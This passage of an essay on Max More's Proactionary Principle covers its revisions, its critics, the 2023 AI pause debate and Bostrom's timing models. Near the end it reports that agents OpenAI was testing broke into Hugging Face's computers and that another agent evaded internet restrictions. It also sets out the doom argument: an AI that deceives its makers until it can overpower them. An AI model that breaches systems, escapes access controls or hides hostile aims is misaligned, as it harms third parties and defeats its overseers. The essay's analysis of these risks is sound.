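In a July 2005 lecture, published in Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues' *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006), More also explained why he thought regulators are too cautious. A regulator who approves a harmful drug may end up on the front page and lose his job, while one who blocks a useful drug hears nothing about it, because the patients it would have saved do not know who they are. This is a good reason to expect a bias, but More chose a bad example, a well-known case in which a regulator was right to be cautious. He said that critics had blamed the US Food and Drug Administration over thalidomide, the sedative that deformed thousands of babies. But the agency never approved the drug for pregnant women. Its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more safety data, and most of the victims were born in countries where it was already on sale.

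### From seven components to ten

More wrote the Proactionary Principle after discussions at Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit, which Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* dates to February 2004. Vita-More chaired the summit, and the keynote participants included Kurzweil, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey and the science journalist Ronald Bailey. Version 1.0 of the principle followed in May and had seven components.

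The principle opens with the claim that freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". In version 1.0 More drew from this a set of imperatives for occasions when somebody proposes a restriction. In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which he dated 29 July, he drew from it a range of responsibilities for anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. Developers now had duties as well as regulators. More promised nine components in this version but listed ten:

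| Component, July 2005 | What a decision-maker must do | Change since May 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Presume that people may develop a technology, and make those who want restrictions prove their case | None |
| Objectivity | Use science and an explicit, published forecasting method, with disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and a review panel | More added the methods; before, he only preferred science to popular perception and allowed for common biases |
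| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities, the risks of substitutes and indirect effects | More added the comparison of all options |
| Openness | Consider everyone whom the decision may affect, and let them contribute | New |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | New |
| Triage | Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | None |
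| Symmetrical treatment | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and count the benefits of technology in full | None |
| Proportionality | Consider restrictions only where harm has both significant probability and severity; discount harm that people can adapt to; match the measure to the probable effect | None |
| Prioritisation | Put intelligent life before other species, human health before the environment alone, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before transient | It applied only to the choice among restrictions; now it covers any remedy for side effects |
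| Renewal | Set a trigger for reviewing the decision once conditions may have changed | New |

More (2005) sent the Extropy email list an "almost-final" text of *The Proactionary Principle* on 8 November, when he was halfway through a book on the subject. He turned the headings into commands such as "Be Open", asked decision-makers to use systems thinking when they trace indirect effects, and merged triage into prioritisation. He also added "Respect Tradeoffs", which kept the total at ten and means recognising that people value things differently and letting them make their own trade-offs where feasible. In his lecture, he had given the example of poorer countries, where people may prefer feeding their children to having cleaner air. The July list has remained in circulation, and an Econlib (2007) post recommending the principle still highlighted triage and symmetrical treatment as separate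 components.

More kept the burden of proof in the same place throughout. In the lecture, he said the principle was not biased against either innovation or caution, but its presumption in favour of innovation is a bias whenever the evidence is too thin to decide. He can defend that bias by pointing to what past innovation has done for people.

Hal Finney, who had argued about the Singularity on the same list in 1998, replied within hours with a doubt about objectivity. In *The Proactionary Principle*, Finney (2005) said that some of More's advice amounted to "inside" forecasting, in which people imagine scenarios and reason about their probable outcomes. Hanson had started a discussion the previous month comparing this with "outside" forecasting, which relies on how similar cases turned out. Finney still thought More's principle was a much better foundation than anything precautionary. His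 doubt matters most for technologies that have no similar cases to consult.

### The principle applied to a crop

In the lecture, More complained that people judge gene-spliced crops more harshly than traditional ones. He said that some methods of fertilising with natural substances cause run-off and other problems that engineered crops reduce. To see what his components add, suppose a government must decide whether farmers may plant a crop engineered to need less fertiliser. Opponents fear that its genes will spread to wild plants, and nobody knows how likely this is.

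Freedom to innovate puts the burden of proof on the opponents and lets farmers plant in the meantime, while the Wingspread wording puts it on the seed company and makes farmers wait. Objectivity requires the government to consult disinterested ecologists, publish its method and appoint somebody to argue against the decision it favours. Openness requires officials to hear from neighbouring farmers as well as the company, and simplicity rules out a model more elaborate than the decision needs. A precautionary government could follow these last three principles just as well.

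Comprehensiveness makes a bigger difference. Officials must compare full approval with trial fields, a sterile variety and refusal, and ask what farmers will do if the new crop is refused. Presumably they will keep fertilising the old crop, and the run-off will keep reaching the rivers. The Wingspread wording calls for scrutiny of only the new crop. Symmetrical treatment means examining the old crop's genes too, since conventional varieties also cross with wild plants. Under triage, the run-off, a known harm, takes priority over the escaping genes, a hypothetical one.

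Proportionality rules out any restriction unless the spread of genes is both reasonably likely and serious. If it is, officials may need to require only a strip of empty land around each field rather than impose a ban, and a government following the Rio wording might well do the same. Respecting trade-offs would let a poor country accept a risk to wild plants that a rich country refuses. To allow for renewal, officials might agree to review their decision after five harvests.

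Prioritisation is harder to apply. The run-off comes first on the grounds that it is immediate and more certain. But it stops when farmers stop fertilising, while genes that have spread through a wild population may be impossible to recall. Prioritisation also puts irreversible harm before transient harm, and More gives no rule for choosing when these criteria conflict.

In this example the two approaches differ mainly over what to do while evidence is missing and whether the old practice must pass the same test as the new one. More has a strong case for applying the same test to both, because pollution harms a river just as much when it comes from a traditional practice. But his claim that engineered crops reduce such problems must meet the same standard, and he gave no figures. The effect probably varies from crop to crop.

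### How much to know before acting

More thinks people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Holbrook and Briggle test this idea on hydraulic fracturing, which forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas. In 1947 engineers at the Stanolind oil company tried it on a gas well in Kansas, with unimpressive results. They had reason to persist, and two years later they and their partners treated 332 wells and raised average production by 75%. Trial and error worked very well for increasing production, but the engineers were not investigating what the chemicals would do to groundwater, and the companies that profited did not bear the full burden of any contamination. Learning by acting therefore requires somebody to look for harm, and those best placed to look may not want to find it.

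Holbrook and Briggle also accuse More of attacking a caricature. They argue that nobody serious wants to stop all industry, just as no follower of More wants to release unknown chemicals at random. They place the precautionary and proactionary principles on a continuum according to how much people should know before acting. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, measures must be proportionate and consistent, take account of costs and benefits, and follow new scientific findings. More asks for nearly the same things under the headings of proportionality, comprehensiveness and renewal. Holbrook and Briggle conclude that officials could use either principle and arrive at very similar policies.

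That seems right when there is decent evidence about a risk. Without it, one official will allow the activity and another will not, even if they agree on everything else. Holbrook and Briggle want to replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk", under which the parties settle who must reduce the uncertainty, who will bear which possible harms and who will repair them. This would fill a gap in More's principle, since he tells decision-makers to weigh harms but doesn't say who should bear or repair them.

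They also worry, more cynically, that people can use either principle to disguise a decision they have already made. An environmentalist's worst outcome from fracturing is pollution, and an investor's is a poor return, so both can call themselves precautionary while recommending opposite policies. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is cautious about fracturing and keen on wind and solar power. More's devil's advocate would catch some of this bias, because somebody would have to argue the other side in public. But no procedure can settle which outcomes people ought to care about, and More's own ranking of health above the environment is a value judgement that many environmentalists would reject.

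### Two revisions by admirers

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, liked the principle but found it elaborate. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium, he cuts its ten components to five: anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking risks (including natural ones), rapid compensation for harm, and redirecting technologies instead of prohibiting them. He warns that More may not recognise the result.

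Kelly mainly argues that laboratory tests reveal only the first effects of a technology. Early critics of the car worried that the engine might explode or the brakes fail, but the worst problems, such as pollution and congestion, appeared only once millions of people were driving. He concludes that nobody can prove a technology safe in advance, so people should try it immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists. He also reports that most past bans only moved a technology to another place or use. He would rather find a better use for it, such as using DDT indoors against malaria mosquitoes instead of spraying it on crops.

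The example of the car supports continuous testing, but it is a doubtful argument for starting immediately. If the worst effects appear only when a technology is everywhere, people discover them when it is hardest to change course, as cities have found when trying to remove cars. Kelly also rejects prohibition altogether, whereas More permits restrictions that pass the test of proportionality. Kelly's rule on compensation is closer to the view of More, who had already praised common-law liability and later applied it to AI. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful as long as someone survives to sue and the companies can afford to pay.

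The sociologist Steve Fuller went much further in an essay for IEET. He complains that Bostrom treats existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, as a threat and not an opportunity. He thinks a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and he admires Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who looked for social improvements that might follow a nuclear war. People who prepare for the worst may find better ways to live even if it never happens. Fuller counts the internet as an example, since the US Defense Department had wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack.

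Holbrook and Briggle describe the political side of Fuller's proposal, a "proactionary" welfare state that would reward people for taking risks and protect them if things went badly. They also relate his contrast between the precautionary and proactionary attitudes to decision theory. A precautionary person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a strategy called maximin, and a proactionary person picks the option whose best outcome is best, called maximax. Fuller's version comes close to maximax, but More wants the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so unlikely outcomes count for less.

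Preparing for a disaster is also different from welcoming the risk of one. Fuller remarks that the Cold War "succeeded on its own terms" because none of the worst scenarios came true, but surviving a risk does not show that it was wise to take it. He admits that people who die in a great upheaval might not share the survivors' good opinion of it. More, who regards each death from ageing as a catastrophe, could hardly accept such a cheerful view of the survivors' gains.

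### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Trial and error, like practical optimism, works only if people survive their mistakes. For a related reason, the futurist Jamais Cascio was dissatisfied with both the precautionary and the Proactionary Principle. In March 2006 he proposed a compromise, reprinted in *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006). He argued that when a technology is promising but possibly harmful, decision-makers should strongly favour "the ability to step back and reverse the decision", while still counting the benefits lost by not going ahead. Responsible Nanotechnology's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) discussed his idea along with the question of whether anyone could contain the genome of the 1918 influenza virus once it was on the internet.

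The same year, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) gave an economic reason for treating such cases differently. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size and likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In a simple model of that option's value, let *p* be the chance that a technology causes a disaster with loss *L*, *B* its benefit if it is safe, and *c* the cost of waiting for a study that would show whether it is safe. The expected value of releasing the technology now is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and the expected value of waiting and releasing it only if it proves safe is (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*. Waiting is therefore better whenever *c* is less than *pL*. People should usually go ahead if they can undo the damage cheaply, because *L* is then small, but even a small *p* can justify an expensive delay if the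 loss would be enormous and permanent.

More can reasonably reply that the study may reveal nothing. In the lecture, he criticised the idea that somebody can work out every danger in advance by thought alone. If the only way to learn is to release the technology, delay incurs the loss *c* and yields no information. But release is rarely all or nothing. People can test an engineered crop on an island or a drug on a hundred volunteers, and learn a good deal while the damage is still small enough to repair. Cascio's principle is mostly a reason to prefer such steps, and More's principle does not forbid them.

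Small steps work less well with things that copy themselves. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who spoke at the same workshop as More, wrote in the journal of Hughes and colleagues about a "nanofactory" that could build another nanofactory in a day. At that rate, given enough material, one factory would become more than a billion in thirty days. Treder wanted international agreements in place before anyone built the first, and he feared reaching them would take longer than developing the technology. Still, he did not want to slow development, because he thought people would understand the dangers sooner if they had the technology sooner.

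### The priority rules and extinction

In every version of the principle, More ranks irreversible or persistent impacts above transient ones, and risks to "human and other intelligent life" above risks to other species. Extinction should therefore come first, since it is about as irreversible as a harm can be, and the discount for adaptation does not apply because nobody can adapt to it. But the phrase "other intelligent life" gives people no priority over intelligent machines, so the ranking offers little help to somebody who worries that machines might replace us and flourish.

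Other clauses give extinction a lower priority. More also ranks immediate threats above distant ones, known threats above hypothetical ones, and more certain threats above less certain ones. In 2005, an extinction that superintelligent AI might cause some decades later was distant, hypothetical and uncertain, while ageing was none of these. So the clauses conflict, and More does not say which should give way. In the November text he letters the criteria from (a) to (e). If the letters are an order of precedence, immediacy comes third and irreversibility appears only in the last item, where it might only break ties.

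In that last item, More tells decision-makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". This counts probability twice, because expected value already includes it. Suppose one measure would prevent 10,000 otherwise certain deaths, and another would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people. The second saves eight million lives on average, 800 times as many as the first, but the preference for certainty favours the first. More may have meant the preference as a guard against people who invent tiny probabilities of huge disasters and then demand money to prevent them. That is a reasonable concern, but it is better to reject baseless estimates than to discount every uncertain danger, including those with good evidence behind them.

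If expected value takes precedence, the conflict disappears and the argument is about probability. But before any ranking starts, proportionality allows restrictions only against a danger of "significant probability". More never says how high that is, and he puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. They have no past cases of superintelligence to count, and a conclusive demonstration of the danger would come too late to help. More could answer that weaker systems would misbehave first and give people time to respond. That would probably happen in the gradual surge he expected, but people might get no such warning in a sudden Singularity of the kind Vinge described.

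## The case against the 2023 call for a six-month pause

In the spring of 2023 More faced a proposal to restrict AI itself, though it was far more modest than Joy's relinquishment. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, earlier that month. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute has since counted nearly 32,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the signatories included many of his friends, who probably agreed with each other about little else.

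### The letter and the demand for a shutdown

The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". They wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent auditors would enforce them. Other AI research could continue. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, public money for safety research and liability for harm that AI causes. They named human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and experiments that give germs new abilities as precedents for the pause.

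Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

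More answered with an essay called "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist who worries about AI more than More does, gives a second-hand account of its arguments and quotes its verdict in *AI Apocalypse* (2023). More called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures "even worse", especially bombing data centres and jailing people for working on AI, which he insisted the proposals implied. Yudkowsky did not deny it. In a note on the TIME article, posted on Twitter and dated 30 March, he wrote that passing a law means jailing people who defy it, and that advocates should be honest about this. He objected only to calling lawful force "violence". He and More therefore roughly agreed on what enforcing a shutdown would involve, but disagreed about whether the danger justified it.

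### The record of doom predictions

According to Cannon, More argued that for centuries people have predicted global disasters from volcanoes, earthquakes, overpopulation or the climate, and have consistently been wrong. More also argued that the apocalypse sells books and films because people like to imagine it, and that they should therefore demand strong evidence before taking the next prediction seriously.

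Ronald Bailey, a science journalist who had taken part in Extropy Institute's 2004 summit, made the same argument in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), citing specific past predictions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, expected three quarters of all animal species to be extinct before 2000.

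These failures are a good reason to distrust confident prophets, but they are poor evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it. Even in a very dangerous world, survivors would look back on only false alarms. Some of the predictions also failed because people took the danger seriously. Ehrlich's famines were smaller than he expected partly because plant breeders had developed more productive wheat and rice, and fear of nuclear war led governments to set up hotlines and sign treaties. More's practical optimism ought to lead him to accept that a warning can look mistaken because people acted on it, since on that view good outcomes depend on people working for them.

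The argument also applies better to Yudkowsky than to the letter. Yudkowsky called the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen", whereas the signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and also asked about propaganda and jobs. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's prediction can still think that a 2% chance of catastrophe justifies a six-month pause.

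More's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only when they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, which Bailey thinks would take nearly perfect foresight. GPT-4 often invented facts and would probably have failed a test as strict as "beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard for convicting a criminal. Bailey preferred OpenAI's stated method of releasing weaker systems first and learning from how people use them. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them all, so the first critical attempt has to succeed. Both can be right about different systems. Trial and error works while a system is too weak to do irreparable harm, but a laboratory may not know which release will be the first capable of it.

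### Countries that would not stop

More expected China and Russia to ignore a moratorium and perhaps use it to get ahead. Cannon reports that More suggested companies instead keep some of their research confidential, so that bad actors could not catch up too quickly while the field kept advancing. *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, a newsletter column about a conversation with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also calls a pause unworkable.

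This is a strong objection to the letter's timetable. The signatories wanted the pause to start immediately and include every key actor, but governments would probably have needed longer than six months just to negotiate inspections. The objection is weaker against pauses in general. In a note of 31 March, Yudkowsky agreed that a plan requiring every country's signature would be impossible. He proposed that a coalition of nuclear powers enforce the ban on everybody else, and cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the idea.

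He had a better answer in the article itself, where he wrote that superhuman AI "can have no true owner". Suppose two governments must each choose whether to stop or continue. If both believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and the pause collapses. If both believe that it would kill its builders along with everyone else, neither gains by continuing alone, and each only needs to be sure that the other also sees the danger. More's prediction about China therefore depends on what the Chinese government believes about the risk, which can change.

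Compliance is also easier to check for AI than for the technologies that worried Joy. He feared weapons that people could make from knowledge alone, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre, a great deal of electricity and thousands of scarce chips, so inspectors would have something to look for. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines evenly matched American and Chinese projects agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors verifying that their biggest AI centres are idle. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to slow down on its own and use its lead to take precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he adds that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

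Inspection would become harder the longer a pause lasted. Cannon thinks secret projects may be possible, because hardware keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause holds until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer machines, and then nobody can govern them. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the limit on computing power over time would delay that point, but governments would eventually have to monitor computers much smaller than those in today's data centres to enforce it.

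### The hardware overhang

More also argued that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Chip factories would keep working and companies would keep building data centres, so unused computing power would accumulate. This "hardware overhang" would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. He thought steady, incremental progress might be safer.

The growth in computing power gives a rough estimate of the jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in September 2025 that the computing power used for frontier training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which is a factor of √5, or about 2.2, over six months. Without a pause, a laboratory might train a model with 1.5 times as much computing power after three months and one with 2.2 times as much after six, whereas a pause would remove the intermediate step. Algorithms may also improve during a pause,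 since the letter left most research alone. If they tripled what a laboratory could do with the same chips each year, the combined six-month factor would be √15, or about 3.9.

Neither figure is alarming for an industry that grows this fast. The laboratories would have reached the same point anyway, and the real loss is the experience people would have gained from the models in between. Bostrom lists this loss among the ways a pause can go wrong. It would matter much more after a long pause, because fivefold annual growth compounds to more than 3,000-fold in five years.

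But a long pause would probably slow the growth itself. Companies buy chips because they expect larger models to earn more money. If they may not train larger models, they have less reason to order the chips and lenders have less reason to finance the buildings, and chips that sit idle lose value as better ones appear. Let *f* be the rate at which computing power keeps growing during the pause, as a fraction of its normal rate on a logarithmic scale, and *t* the length of the pause in years. The jump at the end is then 5 to the power *ft*:

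| Length of pause | Growth continues at the full rate | At half the rate | At a quarter of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Two years | 25 times | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Five years | 3,125 times | 56 times | 7.5 times |

A two-year pause that cuts growth to a quarter of its normal rate therefore creates no larger an overhang than a six-month pause that leaves growth unchanged. How much companies would cut back is uncertain. They order chips and start buildings long in advance, and they can use spare chips to run existing models for customers. If they knew training would resume in six months, most would probably keep buying. They would have more reason to stop if they did not know when or whether the pause would end.

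Governments could also prevent the jump by raising the limit in steps when the pause ended, so that laboratories still had to train and study the intermediate models. Nobody would have the authority to require this under a voluntary pause, so More's argument is strongest against that version. Under Yudkowsky's plan, there would be little unused hardware to worry about while the ban held, because governments would have shut down the clusters and tracked the chips.

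The overhang argument is also hard to combine with the argument from lost lives, because a pause may well do some of both harms but can't do both in full. If laboratories jump after the pause to almost where they would have been without it, medicine loses hardly any time. If the pause instead sets AI back by the full six months, patients wait longer but there is no sudden jump.

### The price of delay

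Of the harms a pause could do, the loss of life is the one More has felt most strongly about since his twenties. According to Cannon, More argued that a moratorium would hold back biomedical research and life extension as well as the economy. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. Over six months that is about 31 million people, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population, so a pause would break even in lives if it cut the risk of extinction by the same number of percentage points.

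The figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that AI would end all these deaths and that the pause would postpone this by the full six months. The letter would have let people keep using existing models and let laboratories keep training specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, as long as these were no more powerful than GPT-4. Even Yudkowsky said he might make an exception for AI that works only on biology, though he would drop it if it complicated the ban. More himself prefers special-purpose AI to general AI, so he could have asked for a medical exception instead of opposing the whole pause. His 1998 economic argument lowers the estimate further. If clinical trials are what holds medicine back, there may be the same backlog of untested drugs even if a better model arrives six months later.

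Bostrom's paper contains a much fuller treatment of the same trade-off. It appeared nearly three years after More's essay, and the model is Bostrom's, not More's. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because without it everybody now alive will die anyway. The simplest version has three assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, people now alive have on average 40 more years. This is world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, with some rounding.
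- If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is 1 divided by the risk, which gives about 1,400 years.
- People either launch superintelligence now or never do. If they launch it, everybody dies immediately with probability *x*.

Launching superintelligence gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years of life, and not launching it gives 40. On this reckoning, people would live longer on average with a launch as long as *x*, the chance that superintelligence kills them, is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

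The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year. Applying Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year to the same choice lowers the break-even risk to about 44%. Both are still enormous risks, but the 97% figure is not robust. The calculation also leaves out consent. A heart patient agrees to her own operation, but a launch would expose everybody to the risk, including a healthy child who could otherwise expect another 70 years.

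The comparison with never building superintelligence is relevant to Yudkowsky's shutdown, if it became permanent, but hardly to a six-month pause. Bostrom has a second model for that case, in which safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during that year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls.

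If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, that threshold is nearly 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch at once. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about eight months, and at 50%, a little over nine years. Someone who takes the danger seriously can therefore use the same model to justify a longer delay than the letter asked for. Very fast safety research favours an earlier launch because the work is soon done, and very slow research does too because waiting achieves little.

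All these delays begin once somebody could launch superintelligence, which nobody could do in March 2023. Bostrom thinks safety research will advance fastest in the weeks and months after such a system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would do more good. This supports More's opposition to the 2023 letter, but not a general rule against pauses. In his summary in *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) writes that slowing down is risky but "might make sense at the very end of the exponential".

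The model counts only people who are alive now. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out other important factors, including an analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk. He apparently also wrote, in a reply in the discussion of the paper, that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct stance. The choice makes a very large difference. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) asked what would be best for humanity as a whole and was surprised to find that risks of even a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is right that the paper could encourage people to rush, but Bostrom's own models often recommend waiting.

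More has never limited his concern to people who are already alive. He wants intelligence to keep expanding without end, and extinction would stop that permanently, while a pause would only delay it. More's hopes for the distant future therefore fit Bostrom's model less well than his hopes for his own lifespan do.

### Pauses and proposals since 2023

Neither the laboratories nor governments adopted the six-month pause, so nobody knows how China would have responded or how large the overhang would have been. Later events therefore test More's arguments only in part.

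The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September 2025, is more ambitious than the letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. By the spring of 2026 it had about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter. More's objections apply to this proposal with greater force. The prohibition has no end date, so it could allow a much larger overhang and a much longer wait for cures. One danger Bostrom lists is that a moratorium becomes a permanent ban, and the vague requirement of "broad scientific consensus" could have that effect, because a minority of scientists could always dissent. However, the statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so most of the medical AI that people can already build would remain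 legal.

In 2026 companies began to pause parts of their own work in response to things their systems had done, rather than to predictions. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent it was training evaded restrictions on its internet access. This pause also covered evaluations of its most capable models and their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training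 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

These incidents are the kind of evidence More demanded in 2023, at least for the claim that companies can lose control of their systems. They are much weaker evidence for predictions of extinction. They also fit his expectation of gradual change, in which weaker systems cause trouble while people can still respond. But the companies responded by pausing, which suggests that a pause can be a sensible part of trial and error, not only an alternative to it.

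The pauses were too short and too narrow to provide much evidence about the overhang. If computing power grows fivefold a year, two weeks add only about 6%. The pauses do show how misleading it would be to blame a pause for every death that occurs during it. About 2.4 million people died worldwide in those two weeks, but one company's decision to delay some of its training can hardly have caused more than a tiny fraction as many deaths.

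OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work without waiting for China to do the same, which counts to some extent against More's second objection. This was close to the pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leading company uses some of its lead to take precautions. But neither company could bind its rivals, and a firm that expects to lose its place may not stop for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address this on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI news agency, September 2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam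 Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps need agreement from competitors, which More thought a moratorium would not get.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The two governments are to hold their next exchange by November. This is some evidence that China will discuss the danger, and an incident channel could help each side learn what the other believes about it. But a government can report accidents and keep training larger models, so the agreement does not yet test whether China would keep to a pause.

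## The case against AI doom and for liability instead of a regulator

More's case against a pause is much weaker if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, because avoiding extinction would justify delaying medicine by a few months. But More also disputed the danger, first in his spring essay and again in June 2023 in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity: A balanced approach to AI risk". Fellow futurist David Wood (2023) criticised the second essay in *The rise of AI* on 23 June, and More defended it in a signed comment three days later.

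The argument for AI doom is roughly as follows. Engineers train an AI system instead of writing out its behaviour, and they cannot read its aims from the numbers inside it. If they keep improving such systems, one will eventually surpass people at planning, science and persuasion while its makers still do not know what it will pursue. Most of its possible aims give no weight to human survival, and nearly all are easier to achieve if it has more energy and materials and nobody can switch it off. It therefore has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower people, who would not get a second attempt. In a debate with More and others in January 2026, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), his point was that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because it may have another use for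 their atoms. He had also warned in TIME that the critical thresholds may not be obvious, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing.

### Eight conditions and their product

More asked how many things would have to be true at once for this to happen. He quoted a list by the essayist Rohit Krishnan, in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, and according to Wood he suggested that all eight of its conditions must hold. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (have its own goals and act on them) and be able to act successfully in the world. It must also be uncontrollable, unique (with no rivals of its own kind) and able to improve itself. Finally, it must have an alien morality and be deceptive, since people who could see its hostile intentions would switch it off.

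Krishnan modelled his calculation on astronomer Frank Drake's 1961 equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of fractions. His original list has a ninth condition, fast development, because people could test and correct a machine that improved slowly.

If the conditions are independent and each has probability *p*, all eight hold with probability *p*⁸. The result depends heavily on *p*:

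| Chance of each condition | Chance that all eight hold | Chance of catastrophe if only five are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 43% | 59% |

Someone who gives every condition a 50% chance should therefore put the chance of doom at 1 in 256, while someone who is fairly confident of every condition gets a figure more than a hundred times higher. Multiplying is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but it does not by itself make doom unlikely, since the 1 in 256 figure depends on the 50% estimates.

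The independence assumption is doubtful too. Krishnan makes it because an AI could have any of these properties without the others. But properties that can occur separately can still be correlated, as height and weight are in people. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second *given the first*, and so on down the list. An AI that is more intelligent than its makers is more likely to deceive them, harder to control and better at improving itself, so the later probabilities should be higher than they would be for an average AI.

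The difference can be very large. Suppose AI could develop in two equally likely ways, and each condition has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other. Taken separately, every condition still has a 50% chance. But the chance that all eight hold is about 21.5%, roughly half of 43%, which is 55 times what it would be if the conditions were independent. Some correlations could instead lower the chance that all eight hold. For example, a system that becomes intelligent by learning from human writing might be less likely to have an alien morality.

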